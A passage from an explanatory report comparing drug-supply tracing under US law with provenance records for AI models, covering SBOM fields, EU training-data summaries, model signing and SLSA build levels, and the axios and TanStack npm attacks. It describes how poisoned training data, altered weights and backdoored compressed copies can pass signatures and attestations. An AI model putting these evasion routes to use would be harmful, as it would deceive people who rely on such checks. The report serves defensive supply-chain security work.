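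Even 37 out of 44 overstates how well tracing worked, because the auditors excluded nine of the 55 pharmacies they contacted. Those nine never provided any records or answered follow-up requests. Counting them as failures would reduce the share of products traced from 84% to 70%. Pharmacies might respond better to an urgent recall than to an audit, but a real investigator cannot replace an unresponsive pharmacy with the next one on the list.

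The audit was also an easier test than it might seem, because only five of the 44 products had passed through more than one wholesaler and most of the chains had just three owners. Drugs that change hands many times offer more chances for tampering and missing records, and the audit provides little evidence about them.

### Mismatches as a warning sign

Even the records of successfully traced drugs were often flawed. Of the 37 products, 23 had missing or mismatched information in fields that the Act requires but the auditors had not used for tracing. Fifteen had a missing or mismatched strength or form, which some companies considered unnecessary to record because the drug's code already identifies both. Nine had a missing or mismatched transaction date. Most of the mismatched dates were off by only a day, apparently because some companies recorded the shipping date and others the payment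 date.

Only 14 of the 44 products therefore had records with nothing missing or mismatched. FDA tells companies that missing tracing information may mean that a drug is counterfeit or stolen. That is sensible advice, but such gaps are weak evidence when 30 of the 44 products had incomplete or mismatched records and the auditors did not report finding any fakes. A pharmacy that investigated every discrepancy would mostly find clerical errors, much as the security staff in the previous section would mostly find harmless alerts.

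An earlier audit suggests that such gaps also occurred outside high-risk pharmacies. Between December 2016 and February 2017, the HHS Office of Inspector General interviewed 40 dispensers, from independent pharmacies to large hospitals. All received at least some tracing information, and 26 received everything the Act required. The other 14 were missing a few items, and two of those had never heard of the Act. The records also arrived in many different formats, as SBOMs did at the time of Log4j.

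### Who owned a drug and where it went

The audit's other main finding is that the Act requires a record when a drug's ownership changes, but not when the drug only moves into another company's custody. Manufacturers and wholesalers often hire logistics companies to store and transport their drugs, and because those companies never own the drugs, the Act does not require anyone to list them. The seller's address in the record may also be a head office that the drug never passed through.

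The HHS Office of Inspector General could not follow the physical route of 21 of the 44 products. For 19 of them, the record lacked the shipping address of at least one owner. Logistics companies had handled 15 of the 44 products, but the records for seven of those products did not mention the companies. Five products had both problems. A single wholesaler accounted for 13 of the missing addresses, so a change in one company's paperwork could have made the result look much better.

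The physical route matters because someone can swap, steal or overheat a drug in a warehouse without its ownership changing. FDA staff told the auditors that they need to know the route to work out where a fake entered the supply chain. Without a record, they have to reconstruct it by asking each owner and each logistics company. The auditors recommended that FDA seek the legal authority to require a record of the full route. FDA agreed that the information was important and said it would welcome the chance to advise Congress. But when package-level tracing formally began in 2023, NABP was still reminding state regulators that the Act is "an ownership law".

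Tampering is easier to detect in AI models than in drugs, because a hash check would expose it even if it happened on a server that no record mentions. A bottle of pills has no equivalent check, and its seal shows only whether somebody opened it carelessly. But the hash would not show which server was responsible, so an investigator looking for the culprit would have the same problem as FDA.

### How long recalls take

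None of this evidence shows how much time the records save. The auditors repeatedly warned in the 2020 audit that missing information "could delay" investigators, which is probably true, but they did not measure any delays or compare investigations before and after the Act.

Some of the most useful information about timing comes from a pilot that began as a study of how to improve recalls. The Act instructed FDA to set up pilots, and this was one of 20 in the programme. For FDA Pilot Project Program's *DSCSA 2023 Traceability with Blockchain / Distributed Ledgers and Digital Recalls Network Pilots* (2020), staff from drug makers, wholesalers, pharmacies and hospitals spent six months in 2019 mapping how their companies handled recalls. By then, lot-level tracing had been in force for more than four years.

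They described a slow recall process that still relied heavily on the post. A manufacturer typically mailed a letter, a reply card and a return envelope. The notice could take from a few days to a couple of weeks to get through a pharmacy company or hospital system, and returning the drugs could take another three to six months. They concluded that significant amounts of recalled product often stayed in the supply chain.

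These are estimates from people who run recalls, not measurements from a sample of recalls. Still, they suggest that looking up who bought the drug was not the main bottleneck, and that much of the delay came afterwards, before the right person read the notice and acted on it. Better records could help indirectly. The team proposed using shipment data to alert only the pharmacies that had received the affected lot. That might well speed up recalls, since people are probably more attentive to notices when most of the ones they receive apply to them. But the team was describing a system that the industry could build, and tried out its ideas on simulated transactions.

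NABP ran a more practical exercise around when package-level tracing was due to begin. Over five months, state regulators and companies sent each other 68 trace requests and responses, based on situations such as recalls and suspected counterfeits. They ran into problems that are rarely included in descriptions of tracing systems. One manufacturer found a request in its spam folder, and its security department had flagged the link inside. Another received a request meant for a different company. A regulator who searched for a distributor found several locations and did not know which one to contact.

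The participants also had no agreed way to time a response, and their response times will be difficult to compare until they do. A pharmacy asked when the clock starts, and NABP concluded that companies needed to agree on a "starting event" and account for time zones. If one company counts from when the regulator sent the email and another from when an employee opened it, both may report answering within 24 hours even though one answered three days after the email was sent.

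In the U.S. Code, Congress required FDA to hold public meetings on topics that included whether electronic package-level tracing is "feasible, cost effective, and needed to protect the public health". But under the same law, the rules could take effect without the meetings or the pilots, so package-level tracing was going to be required whatever they found.

The latest delay gives researchers a good way to measure the effect. Until November 2027, pharmacy companies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians are exempt from package-level tracing. Researchers could compare how long companies just above and just below that cutoff take to find and remove a recalled lot. The two groups should otherwise be fairly similar, but some exempt pharmacies will have adopted electronic tracing early, so the comparison would understate any effect.

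### HIV medicines with forged pedigrees

A forged pedigree can be complete and consistent. In 2021 the drug company Gilead sued US distributors and suppliers in a federal court in New York, alleging that they had sold counterfeit versions of its HIV medicines to pharmacies. According to Gilead, the bottles came with pedigrees that appeared to trace them back to the company but listed sales that had never happened. Some were genuine Gilead bottles that somebody had refilled and resealed, and some contained a different drug.

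A pharmacy that checked only that the paperwork was present would have accepted these bottles. The Act's rules may even have made them seem more trustworthy, since a drug looks safer with a full pedigree. The transaction statement offers little extra protection, because a criminal willing to sell fake HIV medicine will also sign a false declaration.

The forged records were still useful once people had reason to doubt them. Gilead and its authorised distributors could compare the sales listed in a pedigree with their own books, because a forger cannot easily insert an invented sale into the accounts of a company that took no part in it. The false pedigrees also named companies that had handled the bottles, which gave Gilead somewhere to start investigating. But this check depends on somebody contacting the supposed seller, and the lot-level system mostly relied on documents that each seller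 gave its buyer.

Serial numbers make the check much easier because no one has to judge whether a document looks authentic. A pharmacy or wholesaler can ask the manufacturer whether a package's identifier is genuine, and the manufacturer generally has to answer within 24 hours. If a counterfeiter made up the number, the manufacturer will have no record of it and must treat the package as suspect.

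It works less well against counterfeiters who copy a number from a real package or reuse the package itself. The U.S. Code defines verification as checking that the identifier matches one the manufacturer assigned, so a refilled Gilead bottle with its original label would pass. In the EU, most pharmacies have had to mark a pack's serial number as used when they dispense it since 2019, so a second pack with the same number should raise an alert. The US record ends before the drug reaches the patient, so it would not show that a bottle had already been dispensed.

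Diverted drugs, which leave the legal supply chain and later return to it, are harder still. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes a scheme, announced by prosecutors in 2016, in which sellers bought HIV medicine outside the supply chain, treated it with hazardous chemicals to hide the diversion, and resold it to pharmacies in the New York area. The drugs did come from the manufacturer, so a check of where they were made would have found nothing wrong.

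### Contaminated heparin

In early 2008, US patients began having sudden, severe reactions to heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines, and dozens died. Investigators traced the problem to raw heparin from China that had been contaminated, probably deliberately, with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper substance similar enough to heparin to pass the standard purity tests of the time.

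The heparin contamination happened five years before Congress passed the Act, but the records it requires would not have revealed the problem. According to FDA's guidance on package-level tracing, the rules cover drugs in finished form, such as capsules and tablets, so a pedigree begins with the company that makes the finished drug. The contaminant entered earlier, while the heparin was still an ingredient. Every vial could have had a genuine serial number and an accurate pedigree tracing it from the real manufacturer to a licensed wholesaler to a hospital.

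This is the drug case most like the planted web pages in D1. Investigators could have used a pedigree that included ingredient suppliers to work out which suppliers to look at, but it would have listed the contaminated batch as heparin, because the paperwork and the purity tests identified it as heparin.

Doctors and public health officials first noticed the problem because patients fell ill, and chemists then identified the contaminant. Tracing records would have been most useful after that, to find the remaining vials. The manufacturer would have needed its own purchasing records to work out which lots contained the contaminated ingredient. Wholesalers could then have used those lot numbers to look up which hospitals to call.

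## What provenance records for AI models contain

A full provenance record for an AI model includes the model's design, the data used to build it and how its developer trained it. The most detailed official list of what to include is in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's May 2026 guidance on a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI.

### The G7's seven clusters

The guidance proposes 50 fields, which it calls elements, in seven groups, which it calls clusters:

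| Cluster | Fields | What goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the record, when and with which tool, plus the author's signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The finished product's components, how data moves between them, what the product is for |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, hash, design, training method and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, hash, content, origin and licence |
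| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, where to find known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

Most of the model fields are straightforward, such as the name, version, producer and number of weights. The training field covers methods such as fine-tuning, and the author can fill it with a link to other documentation. The author can record the parent model in the model's free-text description or in a metadata field for components that are "largely derived" from another, as F is from B.

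The dataset fields cover data from any stage of the model's life, including testing. The author should give each dataset's origin, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, and whether it contains personal, copyrighted or otherwise sensitive material. The guidance does not specify how precisely to list sources, so "a crawl of public websites" seems to be an acceptable entry for D1.

Under security properties, the author lists protective measures such as encryption, access controls and filters on the model's inputs. None of the 50 fields mentions data poisoning or backdoors by name. The closest entries are "data-level controls", which the guidance gives as an example of a protective measure, and a test score for resistance to manipulation by outsiders. A developer who had scanned F for backdoors could report the scan in either place, but skipping the scan would not leave an obvious blank.

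### Who fills in the record

The guidance distinguishes a record's author from the model's producer because they may be different companies. A product's seller might write the record for the whole product, including entries for models that other companies made. If the product only sends requests to a model on someone else's server, the seller has no file to compute a hash from, so under the guidance, it should enter "unknown" for the hash.

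All of this is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the guidance to matter because customers may copy it into contracts and security questionnaires (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). That seems plausible, but recent US policy on ordinary SBOMs has been mixed. Since March 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to give the FDA an SBOM before selling a new device. But the Commerce Department dropped a plan to make car companies file SBOMs with their annual declarations, after companies objected that the information was sensitive. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew its requirement that software suppliers attest to their own security practices.

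### Formats, model cards and datasheets

The G7 guidance lists what to record but does not specify a file format. The two main candidates, CycloneDX and SPDX, are SBOM formats that their maintainers have extended to AI. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), CycloneDX treats a model as another component, with its own provenance and licence. SPDX is adding profiles for models, datasets and the relationships between them. Either format would let a program search thousands of records at once, but developers could still leave fields blank or enter false information.

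Model cards are older and written mainly for people. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for programs that write such documents, describes them as summaries of a model's intended use, test results and limitations. Datasheets describe what a dataset contains, how it was collected and what it is for. On Hugging Face, a model card is a page of text with a short structured header, where the uploader can name the licence and the training datasets. The site copies the licence label it displays from that header, so the label is whatever the uploader typed.

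### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including models that anyone may download for free, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form and its rules. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and it is not designed to expose attacks.

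How much a developer must disclose depends on where the data came from. If B's developer collected D1 with its own crawler, it must name the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this rule. If D1 contains text from two million domains, a large company would name 200,000 and leave out 1.8 million, while a small company would name only 1,000. The named sites probably supply most of the text, but an attacker's new website would more likely be among those left out.

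The domain rule does not apply if the developer downloaded D1 ready-made, for example from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The developer then has to name the dataset only if it is "large", meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that type (such as text or images) used in training. For D2, the licensed corpus, the developer ticks one box to confirm that it licensed some data and another to show that the data was text. A reader could not learn D2's name or supplier.

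The maker of the fine-tuned model F would have to publish a training-data summary only if fine-tuning changed the base model B enough to make the maker the provider of a new model under the Act. That summary would describe only the fine-tuning data, D3, and link to B's summary for the rest.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal questions to developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) on 24 August. But the office will only check whether a developer filled in the form correctly. The Commission states that the office will not check whether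 a developer used specific content.

Developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January and found four summaries of training content, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. In its document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

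Two of these researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which has continued to assess the public summaries. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, so readers could not tell which pages the model was trained on. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and it lists another 46 models that appear to need one but don't have it.

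Small and open projects, such as the Swiss model Apertus, have some of the best grades in the tally. The graded models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta received a C+ or a C for transparency. The grades reflect how well each company filled in the form. The graders had no training data to check the answers against, so a well-written false summary could earn an A.

### A sample record for model F

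Some fields in these records are much easier to check than others. Anyone who has the model file can check its hash. Checking the list of training datasets requires access to the developer's data or logs. For some fields, such as the model's purpose, readers have only the developer's word.

Suppose a small software company made F. Its record might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry | Who could check it |
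|---|---|---|
| Name and producer | F 1.0, Company Two | Developer's word, unless a signature backs it up |
| Hash of the weights | 3b7e… | Anyone with the file |
| Design and size | Transformer, 8 billion weights | Anyone with the file |
| Parent model | B 2.1 | Someone with access to Company Two's logs |
| Training method | Fine-tuning on questions and answers | Someone with access to Company Two's logs |
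| Fine-tuning data | D3: 40,000 examples, hash c91a… | Someone with access to Company Two's data |
| Filtering of D3 | Removed duplicates and abusive text | Mostly the developer's word |
| Earlier training data | D1 and D2, according to B's model card | Someone with access to the data of B's developer |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Anyone can read it, but the right to grant it rests on the developer's word |
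| Intended use | Customer support | Developer's word |
| Known limitations | Poor at arithmetic | Anyone with the file can test this one, but not confirm that there are no others |
| Resistance to manipulation | 94% on a public test | Anyone with the file and the test |

The fields that anyone can check mostly describe the finished file, but an investigator looking for poisoned data would care most about the training data. A few fields are easier to check in some cases. If D3 were public, for example, anyone could download it and compute its hash.

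An auditor with access to Company Two's systems could compute the hash of the stored copy of D3 and look in the logs for the training run that loaded it. But the auditor could not confirm that F was trained on D3 by training it again, since even an honest repeat would give different weights. The logs also belong to the company, and a dishonest employee may have been able to edit them.

Filtering is a borderline case. The auditor could probably find the program that filtered D3 and read what it was supposed to remove. But if the company didn't keep the original examples, it would be hard to tell what the filter actually removed. Any of an attacker's examples that got through would look like all the others in D3.

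Company Two copied the entry for D1 and D2 from B's model card and has no way to check it. If the company then signs its own record, a buyer may take the signature as evidence that the whole record is accurate, including this entry.

### How complete the records are

Nearly all popular models have some documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found a model card for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Across the whole site, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1.2 million cards, covering 67% of models. The median card was 238 words long, or fewer than five words for each of the G7's 50 fields.

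*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the largest measurement of what the documentation contains. It covers 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The researchers ran a free program from OWASP, a software security group, that reads a model's public page and turns it into a CycloneDX record. The study therefore measures how much information a program can gather from these pages, not how many developers publish such records themselves.

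| Information | Share of records that had it |
|---|---|
| Record's own format and serial number | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Training datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Research paper | 14% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The average record scored 54.3 out of 100 for completeness. That score overstates how much the records describe the models, because 20 of the 100 points are for details such as the record's serial number, which the program can fill in without any information about the model. The lowest score in the sample was 46.6, less than eight points below the average.

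However, some of the very low figures probably reflect the program's failures more than developers' omissions. The program found no mention of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. Describing intended use is one of the main purposes of a model card, so the program more likely missed these descriptions than every developer left them out. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in how the program extracts information may affect which fields appear. The figures for licences and datasets are probably more reliable, because uploaders can enter both in the structured header.

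A high score is not a reason to trust a model, because anyone can copy a good model card along with the weights. A doctored copy of F could score as well as the original. Many of the 269 models with the top score of 68.7 were copies that somebody had compressed and uploaded again, like Q in the example.

### Whether the entries are accurate

A provenance record's completeness is much easier to measure than its accuracy. No large study appears to have compared the datasets that developers declare on a public hub with the data they used. Outsiders could rarely make this comparison because they would need access to the developers' systems.

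Jewitt and colleagues examined about 152,000 Hugging Face models: every model with at least one "like" and the models those descended from. The model cards listed 12,514 different datasets, and the researchers could match 10,193 of them to a dataset on the site. The other 19% may be private, deleted or misspelled, and a reader of the card could not find them on Hugging Face either. Only 26% of the models had an identifiable dataset, even counting datasets listed on their parent models' cards.

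Jewitt and colleagues also checked whether models came with the licence text their labels referred to. Popular licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people reuse a model freely but require them to pass on the licence text. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences, 4.2% included the full text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub that used the models. Most of these developers presumably meant to give their models away, so a missing text doesn't make the label false. But Jewitt and colleagues argue that without the text, reuse may fall outside the licence, leaving a company that relied on the label open to a lawsuit.

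### What the records are good for

Even an incomplete record can help a buyer. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems could ask both suppliers which model each system uses and what data it learned from, and treat a refusal as a warning sign. Morgan Lewis suggests that contracts for higher-risk systems also require the supplier to update the record, so that buyers learn of changes to the model. A written record also gives the buyer grounds to complain if a claim in it proves false, for example if Company Two declares that people wrote all of D3 and it later turns out that users' ratings went into it.

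Companies that sell "high-risk" systems in the EU will need much of this information anyway, because the AI Act requires technical documentation that overlaps with the G7 fields.

Morgan Lewis points out that the records could also help with forward lookup after an attack. ANSSI goes further, describing an SBOM for AI as "reducing response times to vulnerabilities and security breaches", but it offers no measurements, and the experience with Log4j is a reason for caution. Still, a company that doesn't record which datasets it used may be unable to reconstruct the list years later, so there is a good case for keeping records now, even if nobody has yet built the tools to search them.

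The main objection, illustrated earlier by the planted pages in D1, is that accurate records describe where a model came from and not how it behaves. Cesarano and Monperrus add that if an attacker broke into a legitimate developer's training computers, the developer's own systems would issue valid attestations for a backdoored model. In their view, signed build records only "relocate" the problem, since users now have to trust whoever signs them.

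The objection is correct, but it applies mostly to relying on the records alone. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself and should be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Those connections would help with known problems but, as with LiteLLM, not with a poisoned dataset that nobody has reported yet.

Knowing a model's origin can also make tests of its behaviour more useful, because there are far too many possible triggers to try them all. A tester who learns that D3 includes conversations with the public could start with phrases that an outsider might have inserted into a chat. If D3 came from a single contractor, the tester could start by examining that contractor's examples. This only works if the developer names the data, and 61% of the models that Erfan and colleagues examined had no dataset listed.

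## Altered or substituted weights: what hashes, signatures and build records catch

Provenance records are best at catching altered weights, because any change to a file also changes its hash. The remaining difficulties are mostly practical. The user has to know the correct hash and who vouches for it, and then run the check.

### How a developer signs a model

A model usually comes as a folder of files. Besides the weights, model F's folder would contain a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. Changing any of these files could change how F behaves, so a signature needs to cover all of them.

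The main standard for this is OpenSSF Model Signing, which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works for any file format and can cover datasets too. If Company Two, the maker of F, signs with Sigstore, the process goes like this:

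1. A program computes a hash of every file in F's folder.
2. It writes a list, called a manifest, that gives each file's path and hash.
3. Company Two proves its identity to Sigstore, through either an employee's login or the automated job that trained the model. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, which lasts just long enough to sign one model.
4. The program signs the manifest. This one signature protects the whole folder, because changing any file would make it disagree with the list.
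5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.
6. Company Two uploads F together with the signature, which is a separate file.

The certificate expires quickly, so Company Two has no permanent signing key to steal. The standard also allows other methods, including ordinary keys and self-signed certificates. A self-signed certificate gives a stranger very little evidence of who the signer is, since anyone can make one in any name.

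Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says the project's log helps companies monitor signing "such that a rogue insider cannot release new models" in the company's name. Sigstore requires users' software to reject any certificate missing from the log, so a rogue insider has to leave a public entry. But "cannot" is too strong, because someone at the company still has to read the log and notice a signature that the company did not intend to make.

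### Checking on download and on loading

To verify F, a user gives the checking program the folder, the signature file and the expected signer's identity. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the standard's free tool, the program first checks the signature, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. Because each file has its own hash, a mismatch can show whether the weights or the tokenizer changed, but not what the change does.

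Someone could also alter the weights after the user has checked them, for example on the server that runs product P. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) therefore recommends checking a model every time it loads. This can be slow on an ordinary processor. The paper reports that hashing GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds. At that rate, hashing F's 8 billion weights would take just over two minutes, which is fine for a single download but inconvenient for a company that starts new servers all day.

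Sentry instead computes the hashes on the graphics processor as the weights arrive. It splits the weights into blocks and hashes many of them at once, which was up to 269 times faster than Gan and Ghodsi's baseline on an ordinary processor. That speed removes much of the practical reason for checking the weights only once.

Sentry can also hash each layer of a model separately. Developers sometimes fine-tune only some layers and freeze the rest. If Company Two did this, an auditor could confirm from the files alone that the frozen layers of F are identical to those of B, the base model. Few other claims about a model's lineage can be checked this way.

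### Build attestations and the SLSA levels

A signature identifies who approved F, and a build attestation adds how they made it. SLSA's *Build: Track Basics* sorts such records into four levels. They were designed for ordinary software, so the last column is only an analogy:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection | Rough equivalent for F |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None | No record |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes | Company Two notes that it fine-tuned B on D3 |
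| L2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build | The cloud service that ran the training signs the record |
| L3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build | The service also keeps other jobs away from the training run, and keeps the training code away from the signing key |

The record is useful when someone compares it with what they expected. One of SLSA's examples is Codecov, a software-testing company. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the company's program. A build record would have shown that the file did not come from Codecov's normal process, and L2 is enough to expose this kind of substitution. The attackers who broke into SolarWinds, another software company, altered its build system to add malicious code to each new version. L3 is meant to address this problem.

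A product's level also gives no information about its components. Company Two could download a version of B that someone had already altered, then use it to train F on an L3 service.

### Who signs models now

NVIDIA signs the models in NGC, its catalogue. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, also lists Google's Kaggle among the hubs adopting it. Sigstore's developers want every training system to sign its models by default, and have proposed that hubs check each signature on upload and show the result on the model's page. Nobody appears to have published how many models on public hubs are signed, or how many users check the signatures.

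Ordinary software is further along with these records, especially on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Two attacks on npm packages in 2026 illustrate what the records catch.

### Axios: the attestation was missing

Axios, a library that programs use to send web requests, is downloaded more than 100 million times a week. According to TrendAI, a security company, the project publishes every legitimate 1.x release through an automated job on the code-hosting site GitHub. The package registry npm verifies the job's identity, an arrangement called trusted publishing, and attaches a record of where the package came from.

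On 31 March an attacker published a malicious version, 1.14.1, without using that job. According to the project's postmortem, quoted in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), the attacker posed as a company founder, invited the lead maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, and then arranged a video call. During the call, the maintainer installed what looked like a missing software update but was a program that gave the attacker control of the computer.

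Anyone who compared npm's public records for the two axios versions could have seen that something was wrong. GitHub's automated job had published 1.14.0, but 1.14.1 came directly from the maintainer's personal account, which had a new email address (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026, *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*).

But npm's installer did not require the new version to have the same kind of record as the old one. People who asked for axios without specifying a version got 1.14.1. npm has a separate command that checks these records, but a user has to run it.

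A sensible rule would block any release that lacks an attestation if the previous version had one. This would have stopped 1.14.1, but probably not 0.30.4, the other malicious version. The project still published its older 0.x versions with a long-lived, password-like token, so a missing attestation would not have looked unusual for those versions.

The attacker's release lacked the usual attestation, so checking for one could have helped expose it. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), a newsletter by a Node.js maintainer, argues that attestations would not have helped, because the attacker was acting as the real maintainer. That argument does apply to a more patient attacker. The attacker in this case also controlled the real maintainer's GitHub account and might have been able to start the real release job, though doing so would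 have left more public traces.

The newsletter also reports that the automated job OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded the malicious version of axios, and that the company had to replace the certificates behind ChatGPT Desktop and two other apps. A company with a sound signing system can still expose it through one of the tools it uses to sign.

### TanStack: the attestations were valid

Six weeks later, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications. These packages had valid attestations. Linsley (2026), in *Postmortem: TanStack npm supply-chain compromise*, explains how the attacker got them:

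1. On 11 May the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated job ran the proposed code to measure its effect on file sizes, before any maintainer had approved it.
2. The code put altered files into a cache, a store of downloaded packages that TanStack's other automated jobs reuse.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the real release job. The job loaded the altered files from the cache.
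4. The attacker's code searched the job's memory for the temporary token that proved its identity to npm, and used it to publish the malicious packages.

The attestations correctly identified TanStack's repository and release job. A rule that blocked packages without attestations would therefore have let all 84 versions through, as would a stricter rule that also checked the repository and job.

SLSA (2026) said that npm's attestations meet only L2, in reply to several news reports that had described them as L3. Had they been L3, the attack would have been damaging for the standard. An L3 service must prevent one job from altering another's cache or influencing its environment, and must keep the service's secrets out of reach of the code it runs. The attack depended on breaking all of these rules, so SLSA concludes that a true L3 service would have stopped it.

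SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its technical argument is convincing. It also acknowledges that L3 would not have fixed the original mistake of running a stranger's code with the project's privileges. On GitHub, developers currently reach L3 by using a shared release job that someone else maintains, so they have to trust whoever controls that job.

Another clue, outside the attestations, was that new packages appeared on npm even though both release jobs had failed. The jobs failed because the malware broke TanStack's tests. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have caught this within minutes, but TanStack had none. Linsley counts the broken tests as luck, and a more careful attacker could have left them working.

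### How long the two attacks lasted

| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| First malicious release (UTC) | 00:21, 31 March | 19:20, 11 May |
| First outside warning | About 40 minutes later | About 30 minutes later |
| Removal from npm | 03:15 or about 03:40 | No time in the postmortem |

Outsiders noticed both attacks first. The axios postmortem puts the first detections and public warnings at around 01:00. The attacker used the maintainer's account to delete the warnings. Another maintainer lacked the permissions to lock the attacker out and had to contact npm. The postmortem gives 03:15 as the removal time, while Tafani-Dereeper puts it about 25 minutes later. Either way, the malicious version was available for about three hours.

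TanStack's accounts of how the attack was found are less consistent. Linsley writes that an outside researcher found it within 20 minutes, but the detailed timeline lists the report at about 19:50, and the postmortem credits two different people with the discovery. The first report listed only 14 of the 42 packages. By about 21:00 the team had scanned all 295 of its packages and begun marking the malicious versions as unsafe. It could not delete most of them, because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. Waiting for npm's staff to intervene added hours during which people could still install them.

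By then the malware had also begun to spread by finding other packages that its victims maintained and publishing infected versions of them. According to SLSA, it infected more than 170 further packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

### Malicious code and altered weights

An equivalent attack on a model's weights would probably take much longer to notice. The axios and TanStack attackers distributed malicious code, which had to do something suspicious to work, such as reading password files or contacting an unfamiliar server. Researchers could also read the code. The malicious axios 1.14.1 had the same source code as 1.14.0, and the main difference was an extra dependency called plain-crypto-js.

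Nobody can read altered weights in this way. Fine-tuning can change billions of numbers slightly, so comparing two versions would show a huge number of differences and no obvious reason to worry about any of them. A backdoor also does not need to contact a server or read any files.

A model download can contain both malicious code and altered weights, because model folders sometimes include small programs that help load the weights. A malware scanner may find a malicious loading program, but a clean scan does not show that the weights are genuine. A signature covers every file in the folder, so it can reveal that someone changed the program or the weights after signing.

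### Three ways to substitute a model

If an attacker breaks into a hub and replaces F's weights after they are signed, the new weights won't match the signed list, and anyone who verifies the download will find out.

The attacker's best response would be to delete the signature too. Users would then see an unsigned model, which is still normal. As with axios, they would need to know that this developer usually signs its models, or use a download tool that records this and blocks unsigned versions. Leaving the check to users will probably not work very well, since npm already offered one when axios 1.14.1 came out.

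In May 2026 someone set up a fake repository that imitated OpenAI's "privacy-filter". Whoever uploads such a copy can sign it under their own identity, and the signature will be valid, so they do not need to forge one.

The check fails if the user tells the checking program to expect OpenAI's identity, but passes if the user copies the expected identity from the fake page. The identity therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website, and hubs could help by showing verified names prominently. The plain-crypto-js package used the same trick at a smaller scale by imitating the name of the genuine crypto-js library.

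**Someone changes the weights before signing.** If an attacker edits F on Company Two's computers and the company then signs the result, the signature certifies the altered weights as genuine, and every later check will pass. TanStack is the closest software equivalent. The signature would still help investigators by ruling out everyone who handled the file afterwards.

An L3 training service could prevent some of these attacks, such as another customer's job interfering with the training run, but it could not protect against poisoned data or malicious training code.

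For software, SLSA also suggests having independent groups rebuild a package from its source and compare the results. A clean rebuild of a TanStack package would not have matched the malicious one. Training does not repeat exactly, so nobody can check F this way, but it is possible for some later steps, particularly compression.

### Compressed copies

Most people who run models on their own computers download a compressed copy like Q, often from a stranger, rather than the files the developer signed. Company Two's signature on F does not cover Q. Whoever made Q could sign it too, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest maker can sign a backdoored Q just as easily.

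The only sure way to check is to compress F again and see whether the result has the same hash as Q. Liu and Tsai write the process as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

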